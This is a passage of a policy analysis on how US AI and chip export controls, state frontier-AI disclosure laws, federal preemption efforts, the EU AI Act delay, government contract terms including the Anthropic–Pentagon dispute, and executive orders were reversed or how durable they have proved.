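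Congress can also restrict reversals directly. In late 2026 it passed a bill on construction permits that limits the government's power to revoke permits granted by earlier administrations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The Senate passed it 63–32 on 19 November, and the House sent it to Trump on 1 December. A similar law for export controls would bar BIS from removing a chip from the licensing list unless the agency made certain findings or Congress agreed. None of the five chip bills goes that far, although the AI OVERWATCH Act would impose a similar restriction for a limited time.

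### State laws on frontier developers

States have passed compulsory disclosure laws, but Congress has not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois has added a third disclosure law, SB 315.

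The California and New York laws are similar:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
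| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The threshold is the same as in Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025, eight months before the state law was enacted. Fine-tuning after the main training run counts towards the total, as in the rule that BIS proposed in 2024.

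Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and states the extent to which it used outside evaluators. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

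The state does not decide whether the framework is good enough, but the attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework. This makes the company's published promises enforceable in a way that the commitments in the White House Accord are not. The maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The law's effect probably depends more on publicity and companies' fear of litigation than on the fine.

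SB 53 also restores part of what the federal government lost. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, by default every three months. This covers the months when a developer is using an unreleased model, which the federal testing framework of June 2026 does not cover. The office has less expertise in model testing than the National Security Agency or CAISI. California also does not ask who owns large computing clusters.

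New York weakened its statute before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amendments that cut the penalties, dropped the ban and moved the text closer to California's law. Because she could have vetoed the bill, companies had a second chance to change it.

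### Attempts to override the states

Republican leaders and the White House tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215–214 to pass a tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. To satisfy the special rules for budget bills, Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99–1 to remove it. Some Republicans among them wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and the copying of musicians' voices. House leaders tried again with the defence bill that autumn and failed.

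Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which directed:

- the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws;
- the Commerce Department to publish a list of burdensome state laws and withhold some remaining broadband money from states that had them;
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws;
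- White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would do the same.

The order could not repeal any state law. Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. A presidential instruction does so only if one of them gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), after Texas refused to follow a memorandum from President George W. Bush telling state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. The Court sided with Texas because no treaty or statute had authorised the president to override the state's procedural rules.

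An agency's regulation can displace a state law, but again only within powers that Congress has given the agency. The Federal Communications Commission regulates communications by wire and radio, and would have trouble showing that this includes safety reports on AI models. The funding condition has a similar weakness, because Congress controls federal spending. In 2018 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Trump needed authority from Congress to withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies.

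Lawsuits are the more serious threat. The government can argue that a state law burdens commerce between the states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding a California law on how farmers elsewhere raise pigs for sale in the state. The First Amendment is probably a stronger ground. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same western appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. The court found that the state was compelling them to speak on controversial subjects. California could answer that SB 53 requires companies to disclose facts about safety testing, a kind of requirement courts have more readily allowed.

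The most developed proposal in Congress in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced. Trahan published a revised outline on 19 November. Congress could override state laws by ordinary statute, but Kasanmascheff reports that this bill would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Obernolte objected in 2024 to Biden's use of a wartime statute to regulate AI, and a new statute would answer that objection. If the current Congress does not pass the bill, it would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

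### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a test of whether a statute protects a duty that the government no longer wants to apply on time. Its longest list of duties concerns high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

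On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked for a delay. It said the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had to agree. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

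The amendment took 250 days and came into force only six days before the first deadline. The Commission could not tell companies to ignore the law in the meantime, whereas Commerce had told them to ignore the Diffusion Rule two days before its deadline. Companies deciding in early 2026 whether to spend money on compliance could not be sure that Parliament and the Council would adopt the amendment in time. Passing it also required a bargain, which added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

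But the EU postponed the duties before any developer of high-risk systems had to comply, by 16 months for the first group of systems and by a year for the second. The duties will apply on the new dates unless the EU amends the act again. The postponement did not affect the act's separate duties on general-purpose models, which cover frontier developers and had applied since August 2025.

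## What the government put into contracts

The federal government can control an AI company through purchase terms only if the company sells to it. A supplier can pass the terms on to its subcontractors, but the terms don't bind developers that haven't signed a contract, such as a company that stays out of government work or one whose open-weight model an agency downloads. A state law like California's binds every developer above its threshold, whether or not it does business with the state.

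Within these limits, an agency can require a supplier to report security incidents, keep government data out of training, or hand over a model for testing, all without a new statute. It can withhold payment if the supplier breaks its promise. The terms last only as long as the contract. Agencies usually commit funds one year at a time and add option years that only they can exercise, and purchasing rules normally cap the total at five years.

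Purchase terms also may not affect the products that other customers buy. Anthropic, for example, built separate models called Claude Gov for national security agencies, with a different usage policy from its commercial models.

### How the government gets out

Most federal contracts must include a clause that lets the agency end them for convenience, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier does not recover the profit it expected on unfinished work. Suppose a developer has finished $50 million of work on a $200 million contract and expected to keep 20% of the remaining $150 million as profit. If the agency ends the contract, the developer gets the $50 million and its winding-up costs but loses the $30 million in expected profit.

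The clause can apply even when the parties left it out. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a housing project at a base in Louisiana. The contract had no termination clause, but the Court of Claims read one into it because regulations required it. A supplier can recover more by proving that officials acted in bad faith, but courts presume good faith.

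The government also makes the laws that govern its contracts. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it does not owe damages when a public and general act happens to obstruct one of them. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the Army, and a government embargo on shipping silk by rail delayed delivery while the price fell. The Supreme Court refused him compensation because the embargo applied to everyone.

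*United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) limits that defence. During the savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising decades of favourable accounting treatment. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three banks in the case for having too little capital. The Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. In effect, the government had promised to bear the cost if the rules changed. The Court did not restore the old accounting rules, because Congress remained free to change the law.

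Such a promise can be worth a lot of money, but collecting it is slow. One of the three banks, Glendale Federal, won about $381 million, but the award wasn't secure on appeal until 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law. An AI company that wanted similar protection would need an explicit promise from officials with the authority to make it. Nvidia's revenue-share arrangement of August 2025 does not appear to have included one.

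### The limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude

Contracts can also restrict the government as a customer. In 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, clashed over two such restrictions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which the commercial policy restricted more tightly. But the department's policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the department used its models.

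For more than a year the department accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn, while the two sides were discussing a new platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

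On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract through which the department buys AI services, instructing it to include an "any lawful use" provision in each. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

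The judge pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security. The second threat was also legally uncertain. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms.

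Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began dropping Claude within days. The formal determination followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the department, emailed the company's chief executive that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

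The department could have declined to renew the agreement or terminated it for convenience. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, contrasted the designation with a wind-down through "ordinary procurement channels". Unlike termination, the designation also affected other companies' contracts, because the department barred its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, compared with a ceiling of $200 million on its agreement.

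### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Their wording largely explains why the results differed:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
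| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation remains in force |

The California judge found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model after delivery. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it due process.

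The appeals court in Washington read the broader statute differently. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute did not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges accepted the company might have "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant. They also rejected the First Amendment claim, writing that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". The opinion, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that the department had kept negotiating through years of Anthropic's public advocacy and acted only when the company rejected the term.

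The two courts therefore disagreed about the cause of the designation as well as the statute. The timeline supports the majority's view that the refusal set it off. But the contract alone less easily explains the size of the response, since the department could have stopped buying from Anthropic without restricting its other suppliers. The majority answered that a "clean break" was reasonable because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

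Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive conduct, because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious acts. Otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review added that ordinary commercial features might qualify, such as a software company's ability to cut off a customer that does not pay.

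Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create legal risk for contractors that use Claude. The surviving ban is narrower than the one Hegseth announced. It covers Defense Department systems and contractors' work for the department, and ETV Bharat noted that the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

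On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting the request (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They argued that the department had announced its decision before doing the required review, and that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

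The California case was also still open in the western appeals court in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

### Which side the contract held

Officials could not remove the two prohibitions from the contract without Anthropic's consent, and they spent months trading drafts to get it. But when Anthropic refused, the contract gave the company no way to keep the department as a customer on those terms. Even the California judge, who ruled for Anthropic on most points, wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

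Leaving was harder for Anthropic. Hegseth announced that it would keep serving the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the phase-out. The threat went untested because Anthropic had already offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The prohibitions also depended on one supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If those vendors accept "any lawful use", the prohibitions disappear from the department's AI contracts even if the law on surveillance and autonomous weapons stays the same. A statute with the same two prohibitions would have bound the department whichever model it bought.

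The department's objection has some merit, because elected officials and the laws they pass are a more legitimate source of limits on the military than a company's terms of service. But Congress had not enacted these limits, so the contract imposed a restriction that the law did not for as long as the department accepted Anthropic's policy.

Some cooperation continued despite the dispute. The government kept discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defence, and the company kept its testing agreement with CAISI and signed the White House Accord. Those arrangements do not require the government to accept limits on how it uses a model it has bought.

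### From executive order to contract clause

The administration has also used contracts to give effect to its own orders. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He directed agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty.
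- **Ideological neutrality:** the developer does not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order could not require any company to change its model. It told OMB to write guidance within 120 days and told agencies to put the principles into new contracts for language models, and into existing ones where practicable. If an agency terminates a contract because the supplier broke these terms and did not fix the problem, the supplier must pay for removing the model.

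OMB issued its guidance, M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, three weeks late, and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Suppliers can meet much of the requirement by disclosing documents, such as a summary of the model's training and evaluation and an acceptable use policy. This is a modest burden, and the principles are vague enough that an agency would struggle to prove a breach in an ordinary case. Suppliers still have reason to be careful, because the agency makes the first judgment on compliance and can end the contract for convenience without proving a breach.

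In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, proposed a much stronger clause for contracts under which agencies buy commercial products. The clause would have included the two principles and licensed the government to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have overridden conflicting commercial terms and barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The proposal came days after Hegseth's formal determination against Anthropic and would have extended his demand beyond the Defense Department.

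Such a clause can stay in signed contracts after a president revokes the order behind it, but the agency that would enforce it answers to that president. One precedent is Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965. For decades, agencies wrote its rules on equal employment and affirmative action into federal contracts. Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025. The clause remained in existing contracts and in the purchasing regulations, but within weeks agencies were telling contracting officers to leave it out of new contracts and stop enforcing it in old ones.

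The clauses on unbiased AI would probably be undone in the same way. A later administration could ignore them at once and remove them when contracts came up for renewal. GSA can remove a clause even faster. Its long-term supply contracts can run for up to 20 years, but it revises them in bulk by sending all holders the same amendment, so it could remove a clause the same way it added it.

A licence for "any lawful use" may last longer, because it gives the government a permission and doesn't rely on officials to enforce a duty. If a new defence secretary withdrew Hegseth's memorandum, suppliers that had already accepted the term would still be bound by it until their contracts ended or the department agreed to restore their limits, though the department could choose not to use the permission.

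### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

In August 2025 the administration rewrote its predecessor's agreement with the chip maker Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises US chip factories. In November 2024 the Commerce Department had awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion in grants, to be paid as the company reached project milestones, and it had paid $2.2 billion by August 2025.

Trump called publicly for Intel's chief executive to resign on 7 August 2025. On 22 August the company announced that the government would take 9.9% of its shares. The government would pay with $5.7 billion in grants that it had not yet handed over and $3.2 billion from a separate programme for secure military chips. At $20.47 a share, it would receive 433.3 million shares:

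433.3 million × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion

Intel's shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the government paid about 17% less than the market price. Intel had been due to receive the money as grants, without giving up any shares.

Under the new terms, the government received shares, and Intel received most of the money within days. Commerce dropped the milestones and its rights to share in Intel's profits and reclaim its grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel still could not spend the grant money on dividends or share buybacks, and it still faced limits on expanding in certain countries.

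Those remaining limits are based on the CHIPS Act, so the parties could not simply agree to remove them. But the act also requires Commerce to set target dates for funded projects and recover money when companies miss them, which is hard to reconcile with dropping the milestones and recovery terms. Critics have a second objection, that the act provides for grants, loans and other forms of assistance but does not mention buying shares. As with Nvidia's payments, the company best placed to sue had agreed to the deal.

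Intel could have insisted on the 2024 terms. If it had then met its milestones and Commerce had withheld the money, it would have had a strong claim for breach of contract. But it needed the cash for its factories that year, and the bank in *Winstar* had waited until 2004 for its damages. The government changed the November 2024 agreement after about nine months, without having to terminate it or persuade Congress to change the law.

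## Why the reversals were fast, and how the instruments compare

How fast a reversal looks depends on which date one uses. The table below gives the dates for six federal controls on AI and AI chips that the Trump administration ended, eased or suspended. Numbers in brackets are days since the control began.

| Control | Began | Reversal announced | End in practice | Text removed | Replacement | Who reversed it, and how |
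|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, Executive Order 14110 | 30 Oct 2023 | 20 Jan 2025 (448) | 20 Jan 2025 (448) | 20 Jan 2025 (448) | Voluntary testing order, 2 June 2026 (946) | Trump, by executive order |
| Conditions on AI data centres on federal land, Executive Order 14141 | 14 Jan 2025 | 23 July 2025 (190) | 23 July 2025 (190) | 23 July 2025 (190) | Faster-permitting order, 23 July 2025 (190) | Trump, by executive order |
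| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 Jan 2025 | 13 May 2025 (118) | 13 May 2025 (118) | 19 Nov 2026 (673) | Remote-access rule, 19 Nov 2026 (673) | Commerce, by press release; BIS, by interim final rule |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | 9 Apr 2025 | 14 July 2025 (96) | August 2025 (about 120) | Not removed | 15% share of revenue, 11 Aug 2025 (124) | Officials, by an assurance to Nvidia and then licences |
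| Presumption of denial for the H200 | 17 Oct 2023 | 8 Dec 2025 (783) | 15 Jan 2026 (821) | 15 Jan 2026 (821) | Case-by-case review, 15 Jan 2026 (821) | Trump, by social media post; BIS, by final rule |
| Affiliates Rule | 29 Sept 2025 | End of Oct 2025 (about 31) | 10 Nov 2025 (42) | Suspended, not removed | None | BIS, by published suspension after a truce with China |

The table leaves out the quarterly reporting requirement that BIS proposed in September 2024 because it never became binding. Trump revoked the order behind it 131 days after the proposal.

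Counting from a control's first day makes some reversals look slower than they were. The reporting duty lasted 448 days, but Biden was in office for almost all of them, and Trump ended it within hours of taking office. His administration dropped the Diffusion Rule 113 days after the inauguration and announced the H200 sales 322 days after it. The administration had itself imposed the two shortest-lived controls, the Affiliates Rule and the H20 requirement.

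The paperwork usually came after the decision, if at all. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the H200 rule as following an announcement the president had made five weeks earlier. BIS never published a rule imposing or lifting the H20 requirement. An agency that already has the result it wants gains little by deleting old text, and keeping that text lets it revive the control without writing new text.

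### How long executive orders last

Political scientists have measured how long executive orders last, but not how long AI controls last. Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2017) examines how long orders from 1937 to 2013 survived, whereas earlier scholars had mostly asked when presidents issue orders. Thrower expected survival to depend on both an order's traits at signing and the political climate, which changes afterwards.

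She used survival analysis, a method that estimates the risk of revocation at each age for orders that have lasted that long. Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of student notes on the article, identifies her version as the Cox model, in which each trait multiplies the baseline risk by a fixed factor:

risk at age t = baseline risk at age t × e^(βx)

Here x is the trait and β measures its effect. According to the notes, divided government at signing cut the risk of revocation by 20%, and recent authority from Congress cut it by 30%. If presidents revoked 3% of a class of orders each year, a 30% lower risk would be 2.1% a year, and after 20 years they would have revoked about 35% of the orders instead of 46%. The notes are inconsistent on whether popular presidents revoke more orders or fewer, so their figures are only a rough guide.

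The direction of the main findings is better established. Foster, in *Persistent unilateral action*, a 2024 paper, summarises Thrower's work as showing that persistence depends on:

- the political costs to the issuing president;
- whether that president was aligned with Congress;
- whether the current president is aligned with the issuing one;
- the strength of the statutory authority.

Orders signed under divided government tend to last longer. Thrower argues that a president who faces a hostile Congress moderates the order to avoid provoking it, which gives a later president less to object to. In a later essay, *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower attributes the longer duration of such orders to their "higher quality and consensus."

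Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended Thrower's data to January 2021, which brought the total to nearly 6,500 orders. They found that survival models are very sensitive to statistical details. Thrower's main effects weaken when the analysis leaves out a single 1986 order in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in her data. The White House called the revoked orders obsolete or inactive.

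They therefore asked only whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. Presidents revoked 11% of non-ceremonial orders in that period. The chance of revocation rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the signer's party had also controlled Congress. Presidents had never revoked 74% of the orders.

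Lowande and Poznansky also found that presidents revoked orders less often when they had certain physical consequences. They classed an outcome as "immutable" if the order released assets that the government could not get back, moved or altered property, or assigned assets or staff to a particular purpose. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the others. The measure is crude, since software classed 63% of the orders without anyone reading them, but two people coding the same orders agreed 89% of the time.

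*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript that builds on Thrower's article, also covers changes short of revocation. It reports that presidents altered 50% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 in some way, and revoked 31%. They made fewer changes when Congress was hostile or united, or when the public disapproved of them.

Executive Order 14110 only partly fits these findings. Biden signed it while Republicans controlled the House, which should have helped it last. But it relied on a 1950 statute that critics thought he had stretched, and Republicans controlled both chambers when Trump returned. The change of party alone did not make revocation likely, because on Lowande and Poznansky's figures an order inherited by an opposing president has roughly a one in seven chance of being revoked in the next term.

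Trump also revoked an unprecedented number of orders on his first day in 2025, when a single document revoked 67 of Biden's. *Between Two Fires* counts 11 Obama orders that Trump revoked on taking office in 2017, and 25 Clinton orders that George W. Bush revoked in his first year. Research that ends in January 2021 may therefore understate the risk to an order signed today.

### From executive orders to rules and licences

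These studies count formal revocations, but for several of the AI controls, formal status differed greatly from practical effect. By that measure, the H20 requirement would still be in force, and the Diffusion Rule would have lasted 673 days, although exporters had to prepare for it for only 118.

Export rules lack the procedural protection of ordinary regulations, so the findings on executive orders probably apply better to them than to most agency rules. The findings apply least well to licences, because licences expire, the public seldom sees them, and officials can change their licensing practice without revoking anything.

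The idea of immutable outcomes applies here better than the percentages do. Lowande and Poznansky did not count an order as immutable if it only told agencies to write rules or make recommendations, and they noted that policies without assets behind them need continual enforcement. On that test, the reporting duty was easy to undo because the government had to keep asking for new reports. A licence to export chips is harder to undo because it changes where physical goods are.

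### Four explanations for the reversals

The usual explanations for the reversals are the legal form of the controls, the change of party, the unfinished state of some controls, and pressure from industry, and each explains part of what happened. The older controls on chip sales to China, which BIS imposed in October 2022 and tightened in October 2023, are a useful comparison because they are also executive actions and most are still in force.

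| Control | New party in the White House | Not yet in full operation | AI or chip firms opposed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Yes | Yes | Little sign | Revoked |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped |
| H20 licence requirement | No | No | Yes | Eased after 96 days |
| Affiliates Rule | No | No | Unclear | Suspended after 42 days |
| China chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | Largely kept, eased for the H200 |

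The reversals were fast because all five controls were executive actions, which officials could change with a signature, a press release or a message to one company. This shared legal form cannot explain why the administration kept one control and dropped the others.

California provides the best evidence that a rule's legal form affects how easily a president can reverse it. Trump opposed both state AI laws and Biden's federal reporting duty, but he could end only the federal duty on his own.

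Foster argues instead that laws last because strong interest groups support them. In his model, a group that is strong enough gets legislation, while a weak group gets only executive action. When a hostile president takes office, the weak group loses because it is weak, whatever form its policy took. Foster accepts that legislation may also be inherently harder to reverse. California could fit either account, because supporters of AI regulation have more influence in Sacramento than in Washington.

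Foster also explains that executive action can outlast its sponsor by creating beneficiaries who will defend it. Obama's Justice Department issued memos telling prosecutors not to spend resources on cannabis that states had legalised. Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the memos in January 2018, but two years later federal enforcement had apparently not resumed, because the industry had grown too strong. The reporting duty placed little burden on companies, but it created no such defenders because it gave them nothing they would miss.

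A **change of party** explains the reversals on the first day of Trump's term well, and the Diffusion Rule's reversal fairly well. It cannot explain the H20 reversal, because the same administration imposed the licence requirement in April and promised licences in July. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents of the same party as the signer made most revocations of executive orders. The signers themselves made 29%, though many of those were probably housekeeping.

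The H20 and Affiliates Rule reversals both resulted from a different cause, bargaining with Beijing over rare earths. If a government is willing to trade a control away, that control is at risk of reversal whichever party is in power.

Whether a control was finished best explains which of the controls Trump inherited fell and which survived. No exporter had had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, and BIS had never finished the reporting regulation. By contrast, exporters had followed the China controls for more than two years and had organized their staff and designed products around them.

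The controls were easy to abandon because they were unfinished, but that was hardly the reason for abandoning them. An outgoing administration also tends to leave its most contested measures until last, so it is hard to separate the effect of lateness from that of controversy. Finishing the controls would not have saved much either. A final reporting rule would have formally survived the revocation, but BIS could have announced that it would not enforce the rule, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. The government also backed down on the H20 requirement, which was fully in force.

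**Industry pressure.** When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it cited industry's concerns that the restrictions suppressed innovation and impeded access to world markets (O'Melveny, 2025). *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the H200 approval to "relentless lobbying" by Nvidia. The timing is consistent with that, but Nvidia was also lobbying when the government blocked the H20 and during the years it kept the H200 out of China.

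Nvidia's influence also had limits. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the November 2026 rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia's standing in Washington thus helped to loosen the controls, and the later damage to that standing helped to tighten them. Industry pressure explains least about the reversal of the reporting duty, whose most vocal opponents were Republican politicians and free-market groups.

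### Why the China chip controls survived

The 2022 and 2023 controls were finished, but they had the other weaknesses that the four explanations identify. BIS could have withdrawn them by a rule with immediate effect, the White House changed hands, and the largest American chip maker wanted to sell the restricted chips. Yet before the November 2026 rule, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters still needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operated. Morrison Foerster describes a long-term expansion of the controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

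The most likely reason is that both parties wanted these controls, as the lopsided House votes on chip bills showed. If BIS had dropped the controls altogether, Congress might have written stricter ones into law. The administration also shared their aim. WilmerHale points out that the November rule's threshold for Chinese use of rented computing is less than half the 26,900,000 TPP that the Diffusion Rule let one buyer purchase each year without a licence. The two limits measure different things, however.

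The controls were also useful in negotiations with China, because a government that keeps a control can trade exceptions to it for concessions. That helps explain why the administration relaxed the treatment of one generation of chips and kept the other controls.

The licence requirement for chip exports to China survived, but officials changed how they answered applications. Commerce approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers under rules whose basic structure had not changed since 2023. Counting only repeals would make the export control look stable, even though its effect on China now depended mostly on Beijing's own import policy.

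### What a restored control cannot recover

BIS could return the H200 to a presumption of denial with a rule that took effect on publication, but it could not recover chips already exported. The reported US allowance for each approved Chinese company is up to 100,000 H200s, roughly the size of cluster that Biden's order had made reportable. A company that had installed its full allowance could complete a training run of 10^26 operations about once a month, whatever BIS did afterwards.

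The harm from a mistaken approval depends on how many chips arrive before the policy changes. Beijing held back most of the approved H200s, which has limited the loss so far. Chips also age, break down and fall behind newer ones, so a mistaken approval does the most harm in its first few years, but that is long enough to train several generations of models. A stolen copy of a model's weights does not wear out, and a developer cannot undo the theft by moving the original weights back home.

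BIS's remote-access rule also tries to reach chips that have already been exported. According to WilmerHale, whoever possesses the hardware must seek a new authorisation when its use changes, even a data centre that had no part in importing it. The firm also says BIS urged companies that had broken the older licence requirement to report themselves. The rule works best on operators that want more American chips, because BIS's strongest threat is to refuse future supplies. It is much weaker against a company that already has the chips it needs, or one in China that cannot expect more.

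The gap in reporting is also hard to fill. Under the quarterly schedule that BIS proposed in 2024, seven filing dates passed between the revocation and early December 2026. BIS could still use a compulsory survey to ask about that period, as long as Congress keeps the survey power in force, and developers probably have many of the records. But the reports were meant to warn officials before a training run started, so that they had time to prepare. Records collected two years later would come too late for that, though they may help historians and investigators.

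Lowande and Poznansky describe a restriction whose effects could not be undone. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment from local police forces, including tracked armoured vehicles. The Defense Department had no use for most of it and had it scrapped, and the Michigan vehicles became targets for the National Guard. When Trump revoked the order in 2017, the old equipment did not return. Either a restriction or a permission can have effects that are hard to reverse, depending on what happens to the equipment or chips.

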